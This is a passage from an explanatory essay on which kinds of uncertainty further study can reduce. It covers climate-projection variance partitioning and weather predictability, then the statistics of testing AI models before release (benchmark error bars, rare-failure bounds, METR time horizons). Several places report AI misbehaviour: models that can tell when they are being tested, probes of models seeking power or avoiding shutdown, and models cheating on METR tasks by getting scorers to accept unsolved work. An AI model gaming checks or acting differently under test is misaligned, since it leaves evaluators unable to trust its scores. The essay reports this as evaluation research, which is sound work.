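Suppose that of two equally weighted models, one projects warming by 2050 of 1.0 °C under a low-emissions scenario and 1.6 °C under a high-emissions scenario, and the other projects 1.4 and 2.4 °C. The variance between the models is 0.04 under low emissions and 0.16 under high emissions, so *M* is 0.10. The scenario means are 1.2 and 2.0 °C, so *S* is 0.16. In Hawkins and Sutton's models, ten-year averages of global temperature fluctuate by about 0.05 °C, so *V* is 0.0025. Scenarios then account for 61 percent of the variance, models for 38 percent and internal variability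 for 1 percent. In a small region where ten-year averages fluctuate by 0.3 °C, internal variability would account for 26 percent.

In this example, the two models' projections differ by twice as much under high emissions as under low emissions. Hawkins and Sutton assume that the three sources do not interact in this way. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) note in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* that this assumption is not strictly valid, but that a method with interaction terms leads to similar conclusions.

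### From the first decade to the ninth

Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability makes up 40 to 60 percent of the uncertainty in average temperature over the first decade in most regions, and more in North Africa and northern Europe. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest component almost everywhere. It exceeds 70 percent of the variance at high latitudes, where models differ over the feedbacks that amplify warming. Scenario uncertainty adds very little for about thirty years, because emissions take time to affect temperature. By the ninth decade it dominates over much of the globe, although model uncertainty is still the largest component at high latitudes.

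This method holds internal variability, *V*, constant over the century, so its share of the total uncertainty falls only because *M* and *S* grow. Expected warming also grows, so uncertainty relative to it falls at first and later rises. For the British Isles, this relative uncertainty is lowest about 65 years ahead.

Hawkins and Sutton calculate that a 20 percent cut in internal variability would remove 8 to 12 percent of the total uncertainty about the first decade. A 20 percent cut in model uncertainty would remove well over 10 percent of the total about the fourth decade in many regions. But they chose the 20 percent for illustration, and do not estimate which studies would achieve it or what those studies would cost. Their description of both components as "potentially reducible" is therefore closer to "reducible in principle" than to "reducible by a feasible study". They do call for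 research comparing the cost of climate science with the cost of adapting under present uncertainty (for example, by building sea walls high enough for the worst plausible case), which would give the value of information.

The division also depends on the fitted curve, which can include slow natural fluctuations in the estimated response to emissions. Lehner and colleagues tested this with seven models, each run 16 to 100 times under the same scenario from different starting states, so that a model's runs differed only through internal variability. They treated the runs of one model as if they came from different models and fitted a curve to each run. The true model uncertainty was then zero, but the curves still differed. For global temperature, this false model uncertainty peaked at about 10 percent of total uncertainty around 2020. For the British Isles, the peak was between 10 and 50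 percent, depending on the model.

A funder who relied on the fitted curves would have overestimated how much improved models could reduce uncertainty in projections for a small region. Lehner and colleagues corrected an estimate of how much uncertainty is reducible, and their correction did not depend on any change in the climate or in what research could do.

Estimates of internal variability also differ between models. Early in the century, its estimated share of the uncertainty about global temperature varies by almost 50 percentage points across models. Scientists could learn more about the size of internal variability without being able to predict any particular fluctuation, much as valve tests reveal a failure probability but not when the next failure will occur. Its share stays large for some quantities, such as winter precipitation near Seattle, where it still causes more than 70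 percent of the uncertainty at the end of the century.

### Forecasts that start from the observed ocean

An ordinary climate projection does not start from the actual state of the ocean, so its warm and cool spells fall in arbitrary years. An initialised forecast starts from ocean observations, which can stay informative for years because the ocean changes slowly.

In the UK Met Office's Decadal Prediction System, starting from observations halved the error variance of global temperature forecasts in the first decade. Hawkins and Sutton apply this reduction to internal variability and assume that the gain falls to zero at a lead time of 20 years. They describe the reduction as an illustrative estimate from a single model. If it held in a region where internal variability made up half the uncertainty, ocean observations would remove a quarter of the total in the first decade. The real figure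 is probably lower, since Hawkins and Sutton expect the method to work best over large areas. They accept that chaos rules out any gain at long lead times and small scales.

An experiment Hawkins describes on Climate Lab Book shows that the limit internal variability sets on forecasts depends on what the forecaster knows, although he calls internal variability an "irreducible limit". He and his colleagues ran a simplified climate model with steadily rising carbon dioxide from 30 different ocean states. They then chose three of those states and ran the model at least 50 times from each, changing the sea temperature very slightly at one point each time. Across the 30 states, many places outside the tropics had about a 20 percent chance of cooling over the first twenty years. When the ocean state was fixed, Europe's chance of cooling was either zero or about 50 percent, depending on the state.

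Suppose Europe has a 50 percent chance of cooling in 40 percent of ocean states and no chance in the rest. Without ocean data, the chance of cooling is 20 percent, and the variance of the outcome (1 for cooling, 0 for none) is 0.16. Knowing the ocean state would reduce the average variance to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, a drop of about 38 percent. This is a best case, because the climate model has unusually large internal variability and real forecasters have incomplete ocean data and imperfect models.

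How much ocean data can help also depends on the deadline for the decision. A water company planning for drought in the 2050s would gain almost nothing from ocean measurements if it had to approve a reservoir in 2030, twenty or more years ahead. If it could wait until 2049, that year's measurements might help it plan for the early 2050s.

It is also uncertain how much of the variability is predictable. Smith, Scaife and colleagues (2020), in *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, compared model predictions of the past six decades with what happened. They focused on the North Atlantic Oscillation, a shifting pattern of air pressure that strongly affects winters in Europe and eastern North America. They found that decadal variations in these winters were highly predictable, but that the models underestimated the predictable signal by a factor of about ten.

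The signal was hard to see because each run buries it in noise. Averaging *n* runs leaves a signal of size *a* unchanged and divides noise of size *σ* by √*n*, so the ratio of signal to noise in the average is

√*n* × *a* / *σ*

If *a* is ten times too small, a forecaster needs 100 times as many runs to reach the same ratio, which is the figure Smith and colleagues give. They avoided most of the extra runs by scaling up the average forecast to match the observed size of the predictable signal, then keeping only the runs in which the oscillation was close to the scaled forecast. This greatly improved predictions of winter climate.

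An analyst who had calculated the reducible share of uncertainty from the raw models would have underestimated it, because the models represented a predictable variation as noise. Smith and colleagues corrected that estimate and gave forecasters a method for using information already present in ocean observations to inform decisions. The method requires more computing and analysis, but not more data.

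Machine-learning models have not solved the problem. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) compares GenCast, a weather model trained on past data, with the conventional forecasting system SEAS5 over twenty years. Both understate how much the North Atlantic Oscillation varies. SEAS5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.25 with the observed values, and one version of GenCast reached 0.37. Squaring these correlations gives the fraction of variance that a rescaled forecast can explain, about 6 and 14 percent. These figures do not conflict with Smith and colleagues' result, which concerns averages over longer periods.

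### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Initialised climate forecasts remain skilful further ahead than weather forecasts because they predict averages and draw on the ocean's slow changes. Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Whether better observations could extend that limit depends on how errors grow.

In an early climate model from the 1960s, errors doubled every five days. If that doubling time held for errors of every size, each halving of the error in the starting state would extend the forecast by five days, and enough observations could extend it indefinitely. In the strict sense of the "butterfly effect", however, smaller errors grow faster because they begin in small, fast motions of the air. If the first halving added four days, the next two, the next one and so on, no observing network could add more than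 eight days. Uncertainty about the weather in a month's time is therefore reducible in principle if the doubling time is constant, but may not be if the butterfly effect holds.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit using GraphCast, another model trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched a reconstruction of the next 14 days' weather as closely as possible. This reduced errors ten days ahead by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases they fitted the forecasts to 32 days instead, and the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

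Vonich and Hakim regard this as proof that some starting states produce successful forecasts far beyond two weeks. They suggest that small errors may only weakly affect large weather patterns. But the procedure used all 27.5 days to choose the starting state. When they fitted only 14 days, errors after the fourteenth day grew about as fast as they do early in an ordinary forecast.

A forecaster working in real time does not have the next 14 days of weather, but could apply the average adjustment to a new forecast. Adding that average to every starting state cut errors by only 1 to 2 percent. The individually adjusted states reduced errors at four days by 62 percent in GraphCast but only 21 percent in a different model, Pangu-Weather, so part of each adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such states in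 advance, so their result has not made any new study feasible.

It is also unclear whether these models can test the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, find that machine-learning weather models usually lack the butterfly effect, and attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours at a time is skilful for 9.3 days, and small errors in it grow slowly. In the 1-hour version, small errors grow quickly, much as they do in conventional models, but its forecasts are skilful for only 2.0 days.

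Hassanzadeh and colleagues then used a system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones that was known to have the butterfly effect. Neural networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times did not reproduce the effect, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything. A network can thus lack the butterfly effect even when the system it imitates has it, so slow error growth in GraphCast is weak evidence about the atmosphere. The opposite inference would also be hasty because, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution, much of what scientists believe about the butterfly effect comes from conventional models with faults of their own.

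Machine learning has more clearly corrected an estimate of how much data forecasting requires. By one earlier calculation, forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's models train on about 40 years. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how one state leads to the next, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. As with Weinberg's mice, the amount of data needed depended on the technique.

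### Has research reduced model uncertainty?

The best-documented test is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 the Charney Report for the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. Carbon Brief notes that the estimate was largely the same nearly forty years after the Charney Report.

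A 2020 review led by Steven Sherwood combined several kinds of evidence to estimate climate sensitivity. Its main result was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, widening to 2.3 to 4.5 °C to allow for other reasonable assumptions, according to RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a range of 2.5 to 4 °C, according to the blogger justdean in *Climate Sensitivity*.

| Assessment | Likely range | Width |
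|---|---|---|
| Charney Report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 3.0 °C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0 to 4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Sherwood's review, 2020 | 2.3 to 4.5 °C | 2.2 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0 °C | 1.5 °C |

If every range covered the same probability on a bell curve, halving the width between 1979 and 2021 would mean that the variance fell by 75 percent. By the same calculation, someone with a deadline in 2013 would have seen no reduction after 34 years of research. Between 2007 and 2013, the variance would have risen by 44 percent. As with the valve tests, uncertainty can rise even when research was expected to reduce it. A planner in 1979 who classed the uncertainty as reducible would have needed to know that the reduction might take four decades.

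Part of the difficulty comes from feedbacks. Doubled carbon dioxide alone would cause about 1 °C of warming, but warming melts ice and changes clouds, which can cause more. If each degree of warming leads to a further *f* degrees, the total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1 / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, total warming is 2.5, 3.3 and 5 °C. An error of 0.1 around the middle value therefore changes the total about twice as much on the high side as on the low side. Roe and Baker argued in 2007 that feedbacks set a fundamental limit on progress. Hawkins and Sutton replied that any such limits had not yet been reached, and that warming over the next few decades depends less on the final equilibrium. The narrower range of 2021 supports their claim that the limits had not been reached, but it does not show how much further research can go.

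Meanwhile, the spread between models has widened. Research groups run their models under common rules in successive rounds of an international comparison. Lehner and colleagues examined the fifth and sixth rounds, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The table gives each component's share of the uncertainty in local temperature, averaged over the globe.

| Decade | Models, CMIP5 | Models, CMIP6 | Scenarios, CMIP5 | Scenarios, CMIP6 |
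|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 14% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 26% | 65% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 24% | 45% | 74% | 54% |

Some of the change arises only because the emissions scenarios start after 2005 in CMIP5 and after 2014 in CMIP6, so the older scenarios had longer to diverge. But the newer models' projections also differ more from one another, mainly because some of these models are much more sensitive to carbon dioxide. When Lehner and colleagues compared the two rounds at equal levels of global warming, the uncertainty about global rainfall was almost identical, but the newer models' temperature projections for the British Isles still differed slightly more.

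The two trends are compatible because the spread between models does not measure what scientists believe. The 2021 range for climate sensitivity also draws on the temperature record, ancient climates and the physics of individual processes, which can provide evidence against a model that warms too fast. When Lehner and colleagues give less weight to models that misstate the warming from 1981 to 2014, the spread narrows, especially in CMIP6, and the two rounds come closer together. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that their variances describe how far predictions differ from each other, which may not match how far those predictions are from the truth.

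Recent observations have narrowed the estimates only a little. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, 2026) added the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 to a standard method for estimating how fast the planet warms as carbon dioxide rises. A reviewer summarized the result as slightly higher central estimates and slightly narrower ranges. A team at ETH Zurich also used trends in the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it gives off, and their results point to more warming than official projections, according to bne IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. The team argues that short-term natural fluctuations distorted earlier evaluations of the models. If so, internal variability limits what scientists can learn about model uncertainty from a few decades of data, and the two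 components are harder to separate than adding their variances suggests.

A narrower range can also be wrong. Hansen and colleagues estimated in 2023 that climate sensitivity is 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, based largely on the warming at the end of ice ages. Most of that range lies above the IPCC's. If later evidence supports their estimate, the IPCC will have to widen or move its range again, and some of the apparent reduction in uncertainty since 1979 will have been overconfidence.

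### Emissions that people have yet to choose

Scenario uncertainty is hard to classify as either aleatory or epistemic. Calling it aleatory would treat emissions as the output of a random process, but nobody has a record of many comparable centuries from which to estimate how often each path occurs. It also differs from an ordinary gap in knowledge about climate, because a better thermometer or climate model cannot show how much coal people will burn in 2060. That depends partly on decisions people have not made yet. Lehner and colleagues call this uncertainty irreducible "from a climate science perspective" and explain that the scenarios are what-if stories without assigned probabilities.

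Data from outside climate science can reduce scenario uncertainty. In 2026, climate modellers adopted new scenarios for the next round of model comparisons. *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the highest scenario now leads to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6 °C. The old scenarios had assumed that coal use would grow and renewable energy would be expensive, and neither happened. This evidence came from energy markets, so an analyst with access only to climate data could not have used it. Whether feasible data collection could reduce scenario uncertainty therefore depends on which sources the analyst may consult and whether the decision can wait while energy markets develop.

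The missing probabilities also make it hard to say how large the uncertainty is. If each scenario were equally likely, *S*(*t*) would be the variance that someone could expect to remove by learning which one the world would follow. Without probabilities, *S* depends on which scenarios the modellers chose to run. If the low and middle scenarios lead to 1.8 and 2.7 °C, lowering the highest from 4.6 to 3.3 °C would cut *S* by 72 percent. Some of that cut would reflect new information about coal and renewables, but modellers could produce an equally large cut by leaving out an extreme scenario they still thought possible. A statement that scenarios cause half the uncertainty about 2090 therefore partly reflects the modellers' choice of scenarios.

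How uncertainty about future emissions can be reduced depends on who faces it. A coastal town can only try to predict global emissions, while a large country can change them. When the country adopts a policy that makes high emissions less likely, it reduces the uncertainty through control instead of learning. The town can learn from the policy once the country announces it, and may have good reason to wait until then before deciding how high to build its sea wall.

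Xie, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *Towards predictive understanding of regional climate change*, note that scaling regional changes by the rise in global temperature nearly eliminates the uncertainty due to greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists can then estimate how warm Spain will be when the world is 2 °C warmer, rather than how warm it will be in 2080. The method works less well for aerosols, the fine particles from industry and fires, because they stay near their sources and affect some regions far more than others. It also doesn't give a date, so an engineer designing a dam in Spain could learn what the dam must withstand in a world 2 °C warmer, but not whether the world will warm that much within the dam's lifetime.

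## What more testing can settle before an AI model is released

AI companies usually test a new model's abilities and behaviour before they release it. Data for this pre-deployment evaluation are much easier to collect than climate data, because a tester can get another observation by asking the model another question. To see what the test budget alone can achieve, we assume that the tester has full access to the model and that the test questions are a fair sample of what users will ask. We also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, although some models can tell when they are being tested.

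### Error bars on a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, normally picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Its score therefore depends on which questions the benchmark includes and on the outcome of these random choices.

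Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two influences with the law of total variance. He treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imagined population, and the average score over that population as the quantity the tester wants to know. Let *B* be the variance of the model's pass rate between questions, and *W* the average variance of its answers to the same question. With *n* questions and *k* answers to each, the variance of the measured score is

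(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

Suppose the model has a pass rate of 0.2 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half. Then *B* is 0.09 and *W* is 0.16, which gives these standard errors:

| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | No limit | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Asking a model 1,000 questions once each gives about half the error of asking it 100 questions ten times each, though both tests collect 1,000 answers. Repeating questions only averages out the randomness in the model's answers, so it can't make up for having too few questions.

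New questions may cost far more than new answers, because an expert has to write and check them. If a question costs *q* and an answer costs *a*, a tester with a fixed budget gets the most precise score from about

*k* = √(*Wq* / *Ba*)

answers to each question. At $100 per question and $1 per answer, that is 13 answers. A budget of $10,000 then covers 88 questions and gives a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 5.0 points for 99 questions answered once.

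Whether the spread between questions counts as error depends on what the tester wants to know, as it did for the copper content of a weld. If an office will ask the model only these 100 questions, *B* drops out of the formula. The standard error is then 4.0 points with one answer per question and 1.3 points with ten.

A tester could also reduce the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. This changes the model's behavior rather than giving the tester more information about its behavior at the original setting. Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at the new setting. Suppose each question in the example has only two possible answers. At zero temperature, the model always gives the more likely one, so it fails every question that had a pass rate of 0.2 and passes every question with a pass rate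 of 0.8. *W* falls to zero, but *B* rises to 0.25. With 100 questions, the standard error is again 5.0 points, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

Even a tester who knew the average score exactly could not predict whether the next answer would pass. In the example, the score for one answer to a randomly chosen question has a variance of 0.25. Ten practice answers to the same question would usually show whether its pass rate was 0.2 or 0.8, and would remove 34 percent of the variance on average. Unlimited practice answers would remove 36 percent. The other 64 percent comes from the random choice of words. Someone who knew the random numbers the computer was about to use could in principle predict the words, but users don't know those numbers.

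Questions that come in groups add less information than the same number of independent questions. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a single error in interpreting a passage may lead to several wrong answers. Using results from real models, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for the groups. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. A tester who overlooks the grouping makes much the same mistake as a nuclear analyst who draws a separate failure probability for each valve when the valves all have the same one.

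To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. Suppose one model's pass rate is higher than the other's by the same small amount on every question. If the models answered separate samples of 100 questions once each, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 7.1 points. If they answered the same 100 questions, the variation between questions would cancel out and the error would fall to 5.7 points. Ten answers to each question would reduce it to 1.8. Repetition is therefore much more useful for this comparison than for measuring either model's score on its own.

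### Ruling out rare failures

A standard error is little help when the tester is worried about a failure that never occurred in the test. If a model fails with probability *f* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nf*)

If the failure rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 5 percent when *nf* is about 3. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials give a bound of 3 percent, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million clean trials. As with Weinberg's reactor-years, the 95 percent is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

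The test is also hard to pass. A model that fails once in a million trials on average would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million.

Small tests remove almost none of the uncertainty about such rates. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that a model never fails in a certain way or that it does so once in a million trials. The expected share of the variance of the failure rate that a test would remove is then

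| Trials | Share removed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 46% |
| 3,000,000 | 91% |

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours, as in aircraft controls. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that software is this reliable would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so showing that the cars were no deadlier than this would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

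Testing a chatbot is cheaper, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. If a short answer costs one cent, 3 million answers cost $30,000. Checking them may cost more. A person who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, and an automatic checker might miss some failures. If it caught only half of them, the bound would double to 6/*n*, and the tester would need 6 million clean trials. It may therefore be feasible to reduce uncertainty for a chatbot that Weinberg could not have reduced by building reactors, but 3 million trials would not be feasible if each took the model several hours.

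Even a bound of one failure per million queries may be too weak for a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. At that failure rate, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. To be 95 percent confident that a billion queries had at least a 95 percent chance of causing no failure, a tester would need about 58 billion trials without a failure, far more than the billion queries the test was meant to cover.

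The trials also have to be independent. Three million answers to the same 100 questions are not 3 million independent trials of what users might ask. If one question in 1,000 always makes the model fail, there is about a 90 percent chance that the 100 include no such question, in which case repeating them would never reveal the problem.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues tried to get around the 3/*n* limit by recording how close each query came to producing a failure. They call the chance that a single answer to a query shows the unwanted behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". A request for dangerous instructions may succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. A test that takes one answer per query would probably count that request as safe, just like one that never succeeds.

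Their method first estimates the elicitation probability of each test query. It then uses the ten highest values to forecast how high the probabilities would go in a larger set. The forecast assumes a regular pattern in these extreme values. If *p*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* reaches, then

−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*c*)

where *C* and *c* are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest values. Jones and colleagues justify this form with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample.

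Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the top query in 1,000 has 1 in 100. The left side of the formula halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the top query in 10,000 will elicit the failure 10 percent of the time, and the top query in 100,000 about 32 percent. A tester who had asked 1,000 queries, and perhaps seen only refusals, would have reason to expect a serious failure among 100,000.

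To test the method, Jones and colleagues had one of Anthropic's Claude models write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers.

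The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates matter most because they might lead a company to release an unsafe model.

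In a smaller but more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues took 100 or more complete answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases. They also varied the background instructions that companies give a model for different jobs, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average forecast error was 0.05. But it was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test had yet made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does in more open situations.

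A failure can become likely over many queries even when each query is unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86 percent. The method can also forecast this total risk by combining observed probabilities with forecast ones.

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. The forecasts also assume that the pattern among the ten highest values continues beyond the sample. Suppose one query in 10 million contains a phrase that always defeats the model's safeguards, while queries without the phrase never come close. A thousand ordinary queries would contain no sign of the danger, so the fitted line would miss it.

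Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by running query sets at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Nobody can check an extrapolation that large in the same way before release, so a tester who uses it is substituting an assumption about the curve for most of the missing trials.

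### Time horizons and the supply of hard tasks

Short questions are easy to repeat, but companies also want to know whether a model can complete work that takes people hours or days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the model itself may finish much faster.

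METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR pays experts to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the average time of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, such a curve can take the form

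P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on four-hour tasks and a 99 percent chance on ten-minute tasks.

METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the pass rate on the mixed tasks is 0.5, two-thirds of the variance in a single result comes from differences between tasks, and running the same tasks again cannot reduce that part.

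The shortage of long tasks became a problem in 2026. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to how few of the test's tasks the model still failed. She adds that METR, where she works, has to guess how long people would take more often for long tasks than for short ones.

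The interval extends much further up than down because a test can set an upper limit only if it includes tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence about where its ability ended. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in AI progress at the time could have been real or a statistical artefact.

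In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. If the tasks varied as they did for GPT-5, a pass rate from 5 tasks would have a standard error of 22 percentage points with one run per task, 19 with six runs and 18 with unlimited runs. Success on all 5 would only rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 45 percent.

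With six runs per task, reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 72 long tasks, 67 more than METR had. If three experts each spent 20 hours on every new task at $100 an hour, just timing their work would cost about $400,000. A tester who could pay for computing but not for new tasks could not get the standard error much below 18 points. The uncertainty is feasibly reducible if the budget covers building tasks, which is harder to speed up than running a model.

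The shortage of tasks is worse for some questions than for others. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure models at 80 or 95 percent. This is a fair point about reliability, but measuring very high reliability also requires more data. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a model fails no more than 1 percent of the time would take about 300 independent successes in a row.

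More runs also leave the human times as uncertain as before. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which made the intervals 14 percent wider. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Trends are more robust partly because, if every human time were too high by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too, and the ratios between models would stay the same. But if METR's human testers were more skilled on harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

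Time-horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve relating a task's difficulty for models to the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates beyond the longest tasks depend on a part of the curve that cannot be checked by running the existing tasks more times.

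There is some evidence that METR's intervals are reasonable where it has enough tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new figures generally fell within the earlier intervals.

### When the score depends on a scoring rule

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats if, for example, it gets the automatic scoring program to accept work that does not solve the task. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones.

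Suppose a model solves 40 percent of tasks honestly, cheats on 30 percent and fails the rest. Its pass rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Another 10,000 tasks would make both figures more precise, but they would still be 30 points apart. Testers have to decide what the score should measure, because the gap comes from neither chance nor missing data about the runs.

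A different study could still help once they have decided what to measure. If they want to know whether the model could solve the tasks honestly, they could remove the loopholes and run it again. The result might fall anywhere between 40 and 70 percent, because the model may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved. If they want to know how often it cheats when it can, they can leave the loopholes in and report cheating separately. A company deciding on a release may need both figures.

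METR has since built harder tasks and published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about how far AI could speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at work that requires judgement.

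In one of the new tasks, models designed an AI evaluation and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what they called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. No program can check such work, so each additional trial takes a researcher's time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

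## Deadlines, limited access and unrepresentative tests in AI evaluation

More tests give a more precise score, but testers usually have to report before the release date and can see only part of the system. The model may also behave differently once people start using it. Running more of the same tests does not solve any of these problems.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, had access to a near-final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them.

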